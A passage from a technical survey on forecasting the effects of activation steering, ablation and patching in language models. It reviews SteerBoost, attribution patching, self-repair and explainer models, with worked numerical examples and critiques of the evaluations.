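Suppose a predictor of this kind worked perfectly across concepts. In this invented example, each concept has one d′ and four test inputs, and the entries are the changes in logit difference when someone applies the concept's steering vector:

| Concept | d′ | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | +6 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
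| B | 2 | +4 | −1 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| C | 3 | +3 | +2 | −1 | +4 | +2 |

Across concepts, the correlation between d′ and the average effect is exactly 1. But all four inputs have the same d′ for concept B, so d′ can't be used to predict that steering B will help on inputs 1 and 4 and backfire on inputs 2 and 3. Within each concept, its AUROC for predicting a positive effect is 0.5, the same as guessing. Shuffling the effects within a row would change which inputs respond but not the averages or the correlation, so even a perfect correlation across concepts isn't evidence about which inputs will respond.

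Mixing concepts in one test hides this. Over all twelve inputs, d′ has an AUROC of 0.72, but only because concept C has more successes than concept A.

The concept's d′ score still sets a starting probability of success. Steering works on one input in four for concept A and three in four for concept C, so someone who knew only d′ would be right to trust C's vector more. The score is enough to decide whether a vector is worth using, but not which inputs to use it on.

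Predicting which prompts steering will work on for a given concept requires a measurement that varies between those prompts. Billa took five measurements on each prompt and grouped the prompts on which steering had failed. The most common group made up 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the concept. In this group, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering direction, which someone could check before editing. But another 10% to 35% of failures looked the same as successes on all five measurements.

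## How well can a classifier predict the outcome on a single input?

Billa grouped failures after they had happened, whereas Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a particular steered response will succeed. They tested it on combinations of prompt and concept that they had left out of training, and their results are the most direct evidence so far on single inputs. The classifier does fairly well, but much of its accuracy seems to come from the concept and the steering strength, neither of which depends on the prompt.

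### The ASTEER dataset

The classifier needed many steered responses with known outcomes, so the researchers built a dataset called ASTEER. It covers 150 concepts, 50 at each of three levels. Low-level concepts are about format, such as writing in uppercase or using exactly three bullet points. Mid-level concepts are about tone and structure, such as sarcasm or asking a clarifying question. High-level concepts are mostly about persona, topic or framing, such as answering like a lawyer or mentioning physics. The 50 prompts come from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and most are ordinary requests, such as how to make chocolate chip cookies.

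The three models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, are small. Each concept has two vectors per model, a difference-of-means vector and a probe vector, both built from 50 texts with the concept and 50 without. The researchers tried 45 strengths for the difference-of-means vectors and 18 for the probe vectors, which gives 150 × 50 × 63 × 3 = 1,417,500 responses. They generated only one response per combination, so the data don't show how many outcomes would change on a second attempt.

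A small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, labelled each response as under-steered, successful or over-steered. Three people also labelled 600 responses. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83 between GPT-5-nano and the people, and 0.74 between GPT-5-nano and the larger GPT-5.5. The labels are good by the standards of such work, but the remaining errors limit how well any classifier can score.

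The success rates look low:

| Model | Vector | All concepts | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference of means | 19% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Probe | 11% | 7% | 13% | 13% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 22% | 12% | 30% | 27% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Probe | 23% | 15% | 30% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference of means | 16% | 9% | 21% | 20% |
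| Llama-3.2-3B | Probe | 18% | 10% | 25% | 22% |

These are averages over every strength tried, including strengths that are far too weak or too strong, so 19% doesn't mean that steering works on only 19% of prompts. Some combinations of prompt and concept are also nearly impossible, such as steering towards a response of exactly two sentences when the prompt asks for an essay of at least 1,000 words. The researchers deliberately kept concepts that seemed nearly impossible so that the classifier could learn to recognise them.

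### Why success rises and then falls

As the strength increases, under-steering becomes steadily rarer and over-steering steadily more common, while the success rate rises and then falls. This pattern would be expected when success requires both that the concept appears and that the text stays coherent. Suppose that a weak edit produces the concept in 10% of responses and leaves all of them coherent, a medium edit produces it in 60% and leaves 80% coherent, and a strong edit produces it in 95% and leaves 10% coherent. If concept appearance and coherence are independent, the success rates are 10%, 48% and 9.5%.

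*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a similar curve for persona traits at coefficients from 1 to 20. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased. Trait expression peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, presumably because garbled text conveys little personality. A minority of traits, mostly related to formatting or style, benefited from stronger steering.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains mathematically what happens at very high steering strengths. A transformer rescales its final activation to a standard size before converting it into logits, so the logits depend mainly on the activation's direction. For example, if two prompts have activations (3, 4) and (−2, 6), adding the vector (1, 0) at strength 100 gives (103, 4) and (98, 6), which point in almost the same direction. The paper proves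 that steering every token position makes the logits approach the same values for all prompts as the strength grows.

They also analyse moderate strengths, using a simplified model in which each token belongs to exactly one concept. In this model, as the strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as a few tokens take up most of the probability. The position of the peak depends on the context. The assumptions are too strong for the theory to give usable numbers for a real prompt, but the researchers saw the same rise and fall in real language models.

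A steered response therefore succeeds only within a range of strengths. In ASTEER, the position and width of this range vary greatly between concepts but less between prompts. They also depend on the type of vector. On Qwen and Gemma, probe vectors need about 20 times the strength of difference-of-means vectors.

### How SteerBoost works

Fan and colleagues call their classifier SteerBoost. It makes a forecast in five steps:

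1. Generate the first six tokens of the response with the edit switched on, and save the hidden states.
2. Run the unedited model once over the prompt and the same six tokens.
3. Compare the two sets of hidden states at tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6, at the steering layer and at 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 15 layers after it. This gives 28 positions.
4. Compute features at each position and summarise them across tokens and layers. Add the steering strength and the length of the vector.
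5. Feed everything to gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The output is a probability for each of the three labels.

Four features describe each position. Suppose the unedited state is (3, 4), the steering vector is (1, 0) and the strength is 2. The steered state is then (3, 4) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 4), and the features are:

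| Feature | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Steering affinity | Cosine similarity of the steered state and the vector | 5/√41 ≈ 0.78 |
| Deviation norm | Length of the change from the unedited state | 2 |
| Directional similarity | Cosine similarity of the steered and unedited states | 31/(5√41) ≈ 0.97 |
| Deviation alignment | Cosine similarity of the change and the vector | 1 |

Deviation alignment is always 1 at the steering layer, because the change there is the vector multiplied by the strength, so it becomes informative only at later layers. Suppose that ten layers after the steering layer, the unedited state is (4, 5) and the steered state is (5, 7). The change is now (1, 2), with a length of √5 ≈ 2.24 and an alignment of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, so the layers in between have redirected much of it.

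Three more features measure how the edit's effect changes over the response by comparing later tokens with the first. For example, if the deviation norm is 2 at the first token and 3 at the fourth, the ratio is 1.5 and the effect is growing.

### Accuracy on seen and unseen concepts

The researchers held out 30 concepts entirely. For the other 120, they split the prompts 6:3:1 into training, validation and test sets, which leaves about five test prompts per concept.

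The classifier's score is its macro-F1. The F1 score for one label combines precision (the share of cases given that label that actually have it) with recall (the share of cases with that label that the classifier finds). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average over the three labels, so success counts as much as each of the more common failures. A classifier that always gives the same label can't score above 0.33.

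The table also includes a version that knows only the strength and the vector's length, and so has no information about the prompt:

| Model and vector | Seen concepts, all features | Seen concepts, strength and length only | Unseen concepts, all features | Unseen concepts, strength and length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, difference of means | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Gemma, difference of means | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
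| Llama, difference of means | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Qwen, probe | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, probe | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Llama, probe | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

With all features, SteerBoost correctly identifies 87% to 93% of over-steered responses and 68% to 77% of under-steered ones. Successes are the hardest to classify, and it misclassifies 20% to 37% of them as under-steered. A system that steered only when SteerBoost predicted success would therefore skip many edits that would have worked.

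Recall doesn't measure how often a prediction of success is right. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses succeed, and a classifier predicts success for 130 of these but also for 80 of the 800 failures. Then only 130 of its 210 predictions of success, or 62%, are correct.

The high recall for over-steering may also come partly from detecting failures that have already started, because badly over-steered text can be garbled within six tokens. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) shows this problem in responses that degenerate into repetition. A rule that uses only the length of the finished response classifies these almost perfectly, and monitors with equal AUROCs differ widely in how well they warn before the repetition starts. Fan and colleagues don't report how well the outcome can be predicted from the text of the six tokens alone, which would be a useful baseline.

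For difference-of-means vectors, the first two tokens account for over 75% of the feature importance, a measure of how much the trees' splits on a feature improve their fit. Steering affinity and deviation alignment matter most, so the direction of the change is more useful to the classifier than its size. The importance of the first two tokens suggests that the start of the response largely determines the outcome, at least in these models. Larger models may be harder to predict from so few tokens. McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes recovers later in the response, at intermediate strengths, where the outcome is most uncertain.

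Logistic regression on a single steered hidden state is much simpler than SteerBoost. At the best of the 28 positions, it does almost as well on seen concepts, and sometimes better for probe vectors. On unseen concepts, these classifiers lose about 9 to 13 points of macro-F1 (on a scale of 100). SteerBoost loses 3 to 6 points for probe vectors and 7 to 12 for difference-of-means vectors, so it is clearly more robust only for probe vectors, although the researchers present robustness to unseen concepts as its main advantage.

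The researchers also trained SteerBoost on one kind of vector and tested it on the other, using Qwen and leaving out the strength and the vector's length. It kept part of its accuracy, so some signs of success are common to both kinds.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the prompt?

On seen concepts, the classifier without prompt information does surprisingly well. For Llama, it comes within 2 points of the full classifier on difference-of-means vectors and outperforms it on probe vectors. This is probably because each concept's vector has a different length, so the trees can identify the concept by length and base their predictions on which strengths worked for it in training.

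This trick doesn't work for a new concept, where the full classifier is 8 to 17 points better, so the hidden states clearly contain useful information. But that information could be about the concept rather than the prompt. The features may show that this vector at this strength disrupts the model on nearly any prompt. That would help a lot with an unfamiliar vector but wouldn't help at all with choosing between prompts.

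Fan and colleagues don't report how well SteerBoost ranks prompts that received the same edit. Since outcomes in ASTEER vary less between prompts than between concepts, macro-F1 could be high even if SteerBoost ranked these prompts poorly.

Another weakness is that ASTEER's 1.4 million responses come from only 50 prompts, and the 30 unseen concepts use the same 50. Adding more strengths or concepts would give more data on these prompts but wouldn't show whether they are typical. All 50 are single requests to a chat model, so the results may not apply to long conversations or tool use.

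Nobody else seems to have tested SteerBoost in such a setting yet. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) planned to use SteerBoost's geometric features as a baseline but couldn't score them because its experiments hadn't produced a success label for each example. Anyone who wants to use SteerBoost on a new task first needs a large set of labeled steered responses.

### Searching for a strength

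SteerBoost can also help choose the strength for a given prompt and concept. It estimates the probability of success at each of 45 strengths from a six-token run. The researchers then generate full responses in descending order of that probability and stop when the judge accepts one. With at most 20 full responses, this method finds a working strength about 98% as often as trying all 45 does, and generates about 11% as many tokens. It needs about 40% as many tokens as trying the strengths from weakest to strongest and stopping at the first success.

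The classifier reduces the number of attempts, but this comparison may overstate its advantage. Suppose 8 of the 45 strengths work for a prompt, roughly the average for difference-of-means vectors. Trying strengths in random order until one works takes (45 + 1)/(8 + 1) ≈ 5 attempts on average, which is also about 11% of 45. Random order would need more attempts on the real data, because some prompts have only one or two working strengths. It would still be a fairer baseline than starting from the weakest strength, but the researchers don't include it.

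The search is also much less demanding for SteerBoost than deciding whether to steer. SteerBoost only has to place a working strength somewhere in its top 20, and the judge catches the mistakes. An overseer deciding directly from the predicted probability would need that probability to be calibrated, but the paper and its appendices report no measure of calibration.

The classifier is probably poorly calibrated because the researchers weighted training errors on each label in inverse proportion to how common the label is, to compensate for successes being rare. Suppose that overall 40% of responses are under-steered, 20% succeed and 40% are over-steered, and consider a group of cases where half succeed and half are under-steered. An otherwise perfect classifier would give success a score of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and under-steering a score of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. These scores normalize to a 67% predicted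 chance of success, when the true chance is 50%.

### Position along the steering direction

Braun suggested that an activation's position along the line between the two group averages could indicate whether an output shows the behaviour, but didn't test this. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, tested it on single inputs. The method needs no trained classifier, and it scales the position so that the negative average is at −1 and the positive average at +1:

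position = 2 × (distance from the midpoint) / (distance between the averages)

If the averages are 2 and 5, the midpoint is 3.5, and an activation at 4.1 has the position 2 × (4.1 − 3.5)/(5 − 2) = 0.4. A positive position predicts that the output shows the behaviour. Hundia and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B and found that it works on individual multiple-choice questions if the dataset has a high d′, meaning that the training examples separate well along the line.

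Their fuller study, *Sweep Less, Steer More*, adds Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. It measures the agreement between prediction and outcome with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing. The multiple-choice results fall into two groups:

| Behaviour | Highest d′ at any layer | Matthews coefficient, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | 7.6 to 10.0 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
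| Corrigibility | 5.0 to 6.0 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| Hallucination | 5.0 to 6.0 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Sycophancy | 2.0 to 2.5 | −0.07 to 0.11 |
| Survival instinct | 1.7 to 1.9 | 0.22 to 0.30 |

(For corrigibility in Llama, every steered answer showed the behaviour, which leaves the coefficient undefined, so the table's range includes the accuracy of 1.00 instead.)

The near-perfect scores are less useful than they look, because the activation comes from an unedited run over the question and the letter that the steered model has already chosen. The activation's position therefore shows whether the model represents that letter as, say, the short-sighted option, but a researcher can look up which option the letter stands for in the answer key. The results also can't show how high d′ has to be, because they cover only five behaviours, none with a highest d′ between 2.5 and 5.

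The method fails on free text, where it would be more valuable because there is no answer key. Most of the coefficients are near zero, and with about 30 test responses, guessing can produce values between about -0.36 and 0.36. Several of the apparently perfect scores come from settings in which every steered response showed the behaviour, so there were no failures to detect.

Predictions can also be poor when d′ is high. Vectors built from the last token of the prompt had d′ values of up to 29, far above any in the multiple-choice tests, but their predictions were still mostly near chance. The training activations for these vectors come from just before the model starts to write, while the test activations come from the finished response. Good separation along a line at one point in the text evidently doesn't guarantee that the line is informative at another.

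### Forecasts from the prompt alone

SteerBoost needs a few steered tokens and the position test needs a whole response. Two studies from 2026 use only the prompt, but they predict which layers to steer instead of whether steering will succeed.

*Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) used 13 of the multiple-choice datasets that Tan and colleagues studied. Choosing the best layer for each question in hindsight raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, compared with the best single layer for the whole dataset. Gadgil, Lin and Lee also trained a small neural network to predict the best layer from an embedding of the prompt, a vector that summarises its meaning. Steering at the predicted layer consistently worked better than steering at a fixed one. So the prompt contains information about how an edit will act, although the best layer for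 an anti-steerable question may only be the least harmful one.

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, used a network to rank a model's layers for each prompt. They steered three layers at once in Llama-3-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B, on yes-or-no questions about six persona traits. On questions where steering had room to help, steering the network's top three layers achieved 93% of the gain from the best possible three in Llama and 66% in Aya, averaged over the traits. The Aya figure is uncertain because some traits had fewer than 20 such questions.

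They compared this with a much cruder rule. A separate classifier predicts from the prompt which answer, "Yes" or "No", shows the trait, and the rule uses one fixed set of three layers for "Yes" and another for "No". The network beat this rule in only 4 of 12 settings in Llama and in none of 12 in Aya. The rule had an advantage, since finding its two sets took 155 times as many steered runs. With equal numbers of steered runs, the rule still won in every Aya setting but lost in 8 of 12 in Llama.

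The network may therefore have learned little from the prompt beyond which answer shows the trait. This fits the finding by Tan and colleagues that a vector often works much better for one answer option than for the other, and it is another reason to doubt that multiple-choice results will carry over to free text. The prompts also differ in other ways that matter, but the network captures little of this difference. In all 12 settings that Nelwan and Wicaksono tested, a question's own best layers worked better than those of another question with the same answer.

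The classifier that predicts "Yes" or "No" has an AUROC of at least 0.949, and its predicted probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by less than 6 percentage points on average. These are probabilities that a given answer shows the trait, so a prediction of 90% does not imply that steering has a 90% chance of working.

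## Can the effect of an ablation or patch be predicted without running it?

Researchers who ablate or patch a model to find out which components matter have many components to test. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each one separately would take as many runs of the model. The standard shortcut estimates the effects from the model's gradients. A newer method trains a language model to predict the outcome in words. Unlike d′, both methods give a separate forecast for each prompt.

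### The gradient estimate

Let F be the output measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of one component's activation a, with everything else about the prompt fixed. A patch changes a to a + δ. The Taylor expansion of F is:

F(a + δ) = F(a) + gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

The gradient is the rate at which F changes with each number in a, and H, the Hessian, describes how that rate itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

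estimated effect = gradient × change in activation

If the gradient is (0.3, 0.4) and the patch changes the activation by (−1, 2), the estimated effect is −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5. For a zero ablation, the change is minus the activation.

One backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so forecasting the effects of all possible patches between two prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) identifies this method with "input times gradient", which comes from earlier work on explaining neural networks. The same assumption of local linearity motivates some of the feature-screening scores described earlier.

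### Flat regions and cancelling paths

The estimate assumes that the effect keeps growing at its initial rate. Consider a unit that applies a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−x). At an input of 6, the output is 0.998 and the gradient is 0.0025, because the curve is almost flat there. Ablating the input by setting it to 0 changes it by −6, so the estimated effect is about −0.015. The output actually falls from 0.998 to 0.5, which is more than 30 times the estimated change.

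Attention has the same problem. A head compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from each token it can read, and the resulting scores determine each token's weight. If only one key changes, the weight on its token is a sigmoid of its score. In Pythia-12B, an open research model, Kramár and colleagues found that many badly underestimated components were keys and queries whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after. For all keys and queries together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

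Another remedy, the idea behind integrated gradients, is to average the gradient over several points between the old and new activations. In the sigmoid example, the gradients at 5, 3 and 1 average 0.083, and multiplying by −6 gives −0.497, almost exactly right. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a variant that uses less compute. It takes these points between the embeddings of the two prompts, so all components share the same few passes.

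Gradients can also overestimate the effect of an ablation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) gives the example of multiplying 4x by 5x when the input x is 3. The product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting x to zero removes 180. The gradient estimate is 360, because it counts the full 180 once through each factor.

A third kind of error arises when a component affects the output along two paths and the effects nearly cancel. Suppose removing the component changes the output by −1.0 directly and by +0.9 through later layers, for a total of −0.1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, giving +0.99, the estimated total is −0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, then average the absolute values. When the blocked layer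 is the one that carries the second path, the second effect no longer cancels the first in the estimate.

This fix needs a backward pass for every layer. It also takes absolute values, which discards the sign, so it can help find components that matter but can't predict whether patching one will raise or lower the logit difference. The fix helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because which effects cancel depends on the prompt. Predictions for single prompts are therefore more prone to this error than predictions of averages.

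### A bound on missed effects

Kramár and colleagues don't use the estimates as a substitute for patching. They rank the components by estimated effect and then patch the top ones for real. This exposes overestimates quickly, but a badly underestimated component may never reach the top of the list. They therefore add a statistical check:

1. Set aside the components with the largest estimates, for instance the top 1,024.
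2. Patch random subsets of components, all members of a subset at once, and record the effect each time.
3. For each remaining component, compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average of those that don't.
4. Use a t-test to find the smallest size that the component's effect is unlikely to exceed, at a confidence level such as 99%. The largest of these sizes is the bound for all the remaining components.

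The check assumes that the effects of patched components are roughly additive and that the measurements are close to normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found the second assumption mostly reasonable on inspection and suggested a bootstrap test for when it isn't.

When the subsets come from many prompts, the bound applies to a component's average effect over them. If a component adds 2 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero, and no bound on the average would reveal these effects. One can also compute the bound for a single pair of prompts, but the sampling then takes much more computation per prompt.

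### Self-repair

Later layers can make up for an ablated component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. The paper reported this even for models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units and might have explained the redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how later computation compensates for ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output contributes to the logit of the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later computation has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied enormously between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct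 token's logit. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relationship to the change in the logit after ablation.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and every other contribution grows:

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

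Here r is the old factor divided by the new one. With r = 1.02, an original logit of 15 and a direct effect that falls by 0.5, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the drop. Rushing and Nanda think this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair. Small sets of neurons also contribute, because they normally cancel part of the head's output and have less to cancel once it is gone. These neurons vary from prompt to prompt.

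Self-repair makes forecasts based on the direct effect alone unreliable, but it isn't necessarily a problem for attribution patching. The gradient passes through the later layers, so it includes their response as long as that response is roughly linear. Attribution patching becomes inaccurate when the later layers compensate weakly for small changes and strongly for large ones, or the reverse.

Edin and colleagues describe a form of self-repair within attention. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Ablating the first token's score makes the softmax move its weight to the second token, and the output is still 1. Only ablating both scores brings the output to 0. The gradient for either score is close to zero, which correctly predicts the effect of ablating that score alone but is a misleading sign of whether the score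 matters.

Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass to approximate the effect of perturbing several scores together. It does well at finding groups of components that jointly produce a behaviour. But in a later comparison by Zhang and Wang (2026), *When Attribution Patching Lies*, it predicted the effect of a single patch less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict an ablation or to measure importance.

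### How large are the errors?

Zhang and Wang compared estimates with real patches on five model families. They took the five components with the largest true effects and divided the average error by the range of true effects. Their own method adds the second-order term from the Taylor expansion, either once or in five smaller steps along the way from the old activation to the new one:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
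|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, year ranges | 7% | 1% | not reported |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53% | 51% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 61% | 57% | 57% |

In the indirect-object task, the model completes sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to". The corrections work well on this task except in Pythia-410M, where the patches change the activations so much that a single correction overshoots. The corrections barely help on factual prompts, which is odd because the error for a smooth function should vanish as the number of steps grows. Either the effect changes very abruptly between the two activations or something other than curvature causes the error.

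Most of the prediction error comes from the rest of the network rather than from the patched component's own nonlinearity. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the component's own curvature gave worse predictions than making no correction.

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to forecast when an estimate will be wrong. Their reliability score is its size divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

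score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimated effect|)

For the sigmoid at 6, the second-order term is −0.044 and the estimate is −0.015, so the score is about 3. Even a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding the second-order term to the estimate gives −0.059, still far from the true −0.50, so a high score can correctly indicate a bad estimate even when the one-step correction can't fix it.

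On 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, the score had an AUROC of 0.70 for detecting relative errors above 50%. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of these errors, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had them. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates had such errors, compared with about 3% of the unflagged ones. The score is therefore more useful for deciding which estimates to trust than for identifying the wrong ones. It did flag a head in GPT-2 that ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching.

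*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for tracing an output back through a network. Among other changes, the rules treat attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. In GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation between estimated and true effects of the feed-forward blocks from 0.006 to 0.956 on the indirect-object task. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. However, correlation doesn't measure overall scale, so estimates that were always double the true effects would still have a correlation of 1.

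Results on one model do not reliably predict results on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested attribution patching on models that control robots. In one of them, π0.5, the estimates had no significant correlation with the true effects (0.089). For changes to the direction in an instruction, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect than for any other change tested, but the real effect was negative.

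A few real patches can show how the estimates tend to err. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small, representative sample of the neurons in a layer, take the median error of the estimates, and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use the remaining computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this gave 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because the result got worse in eight of nine settings when they took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead.

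They also tried to learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts. This reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual prompts, but raised it by 52% on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B. They then used past errors to choose which components to patch on a new prompt. With the smallest budget, and counting the earlier measurements, this ranged from 12% better to 29% worse than patching the components with the largest estimated effects.

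The difficulty depends heavily on the task. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, checking the largest estimates with real patches brought the total error down to 1% of the total effect after 32 patches for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for indirect objects and 5,664 for facts.

### Training a model to state the outcome

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a language model, the explainer, to predict what a patch will do to another model, the target. They use factual prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of permitted answers. To make the patch, they average the activations from the matching prompt about Rome over a block of eight or nine layers, then replace the activation at one token in each of those layers with that average.

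The explainer receives the prompt, the position of the patch and the averaged activation, which the researchers insert as if it were a word embedding. It must then state whether the output would change and name the resulting answer. Both must be right for an exact match. The F1 score is a macro-F1 on a scale of 100 and covers only whether the output changes. Li and colleagues sampled the data so that about half of the patches change the output. Otherwise most would not, and an explainer could do well by always predicting no change.

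| Target | Explainer | Exact match | F1 for whether the output changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, without the activation | 59.9% | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, without the activation | 45.2% | 73.9 |
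| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2% | 31.4 |

Training clearly helps, but the untrained models are a weak baseline, since a coin toss would give an F1 of about 50. Explainers that never receive the activation are a more informative comparison. They score only 3 to 4 points lower, so most of the explainers' accuracy comes from the prompt and the position of the patch.

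The position of a patch is enough to predict fairly well whether it will change the output. Li and colleagues list how often patches changed the output of Llama-3.1-8B for each type of token and block of layers. In the training data, patching the last token of the subject changed the output in 92% of cases in the first eight layers but only 36% in the last eight. A simple rule predicts whichever outcome was more common in training for the same block of layers and type of token (subject, relation, correct answer option or another option). On the test set, this rule has an F1 of about 74, the same as Llama without the activation and only 3 or 4 points below Llama with it. If the rule also uses which option answers the other prompt, its F1 is about 82, which is better than any trained explainer for this target.

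The explainers still have some use because they also predict the new answer, which the rule can't do. But the F1 scores are weak evidence that the explainers can distinguish between two prompts patched in the same place.

The explainers also give answers without probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could write, so in principle one could read off the probability of "would change". Li and colleagues' three measures (exact match, F1 and whether the named answer is right) don't test whether such probabilities match observed frequencies. The balanced training data would also distort them, much as SteerBoost's label weights do. If only 10% of patches change the output in normal use, an explainer that is perfectly calibrated on the balanced data and gives a patch an 80% chance of changing the output should instead give it about 31%.

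### Does a model predict itself best?

Explainers predicted each target's outcomes best when they started from the same model as the target. Li and colleagues interpret this as privileged access, meaning a model can learn to explain its own internal computations more accurately than another model can. They found the same pattern when they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question and asked how the answer would change. Qwen's predictions of its own answers were exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama's predictions of Qwen's answers.

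The rival interpretation is that having similar activations helps, rather than being the same model. The best evidence is from another of Li and colleagues' tasks, in which models describe which texts activate a given feature of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with very similar activations, did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself (77.0 against 76.2 out of 100), while Qwen scored 70.3. For features of Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-tuned version did much better than the original (57 against 43). The much larger Llama-3.1-70B improved when the researchers first trained a mapping from the target's activations to its own. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such an advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own representational space, while any other model needs a translation.

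The patching results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that Qwen shares much of the target's knowledge. An exact match requires the explainer to name the target's answer, and Qwen presumably knows much the same facts and makes the same mistakes because it started out as the same model. Reading the activation more easily can't be the main reason for Qwen's advantage, since Qwen gets more exact matches without the activation (59.9%) than Llama does with it (54.1%). Giving both explainers the target's unedited answer would show how much of the gap remains.

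Studies of ordinary behaviour, without any internal edit, disagree about privileged access:

- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from a different model family did, even when the other explainer was stronger.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same data about each other's behaviour and their own. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.
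- Barez and colleagues cite a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predict another model's.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models predict themselves better because the predictor and the target have the same learned abstractions, but that this doesn't show that models observe their own processing.

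Under each interpretation, the practical advice for someone who only wants accurate forecasts is to train the explainer from the target or a close relative. Which interpretation is right matters more to an overseer who doesn't trust the target to report on itself. If similarity is enough, the overseer could train the explainer from an earlier version of the model.

### Finding a fact and editing it

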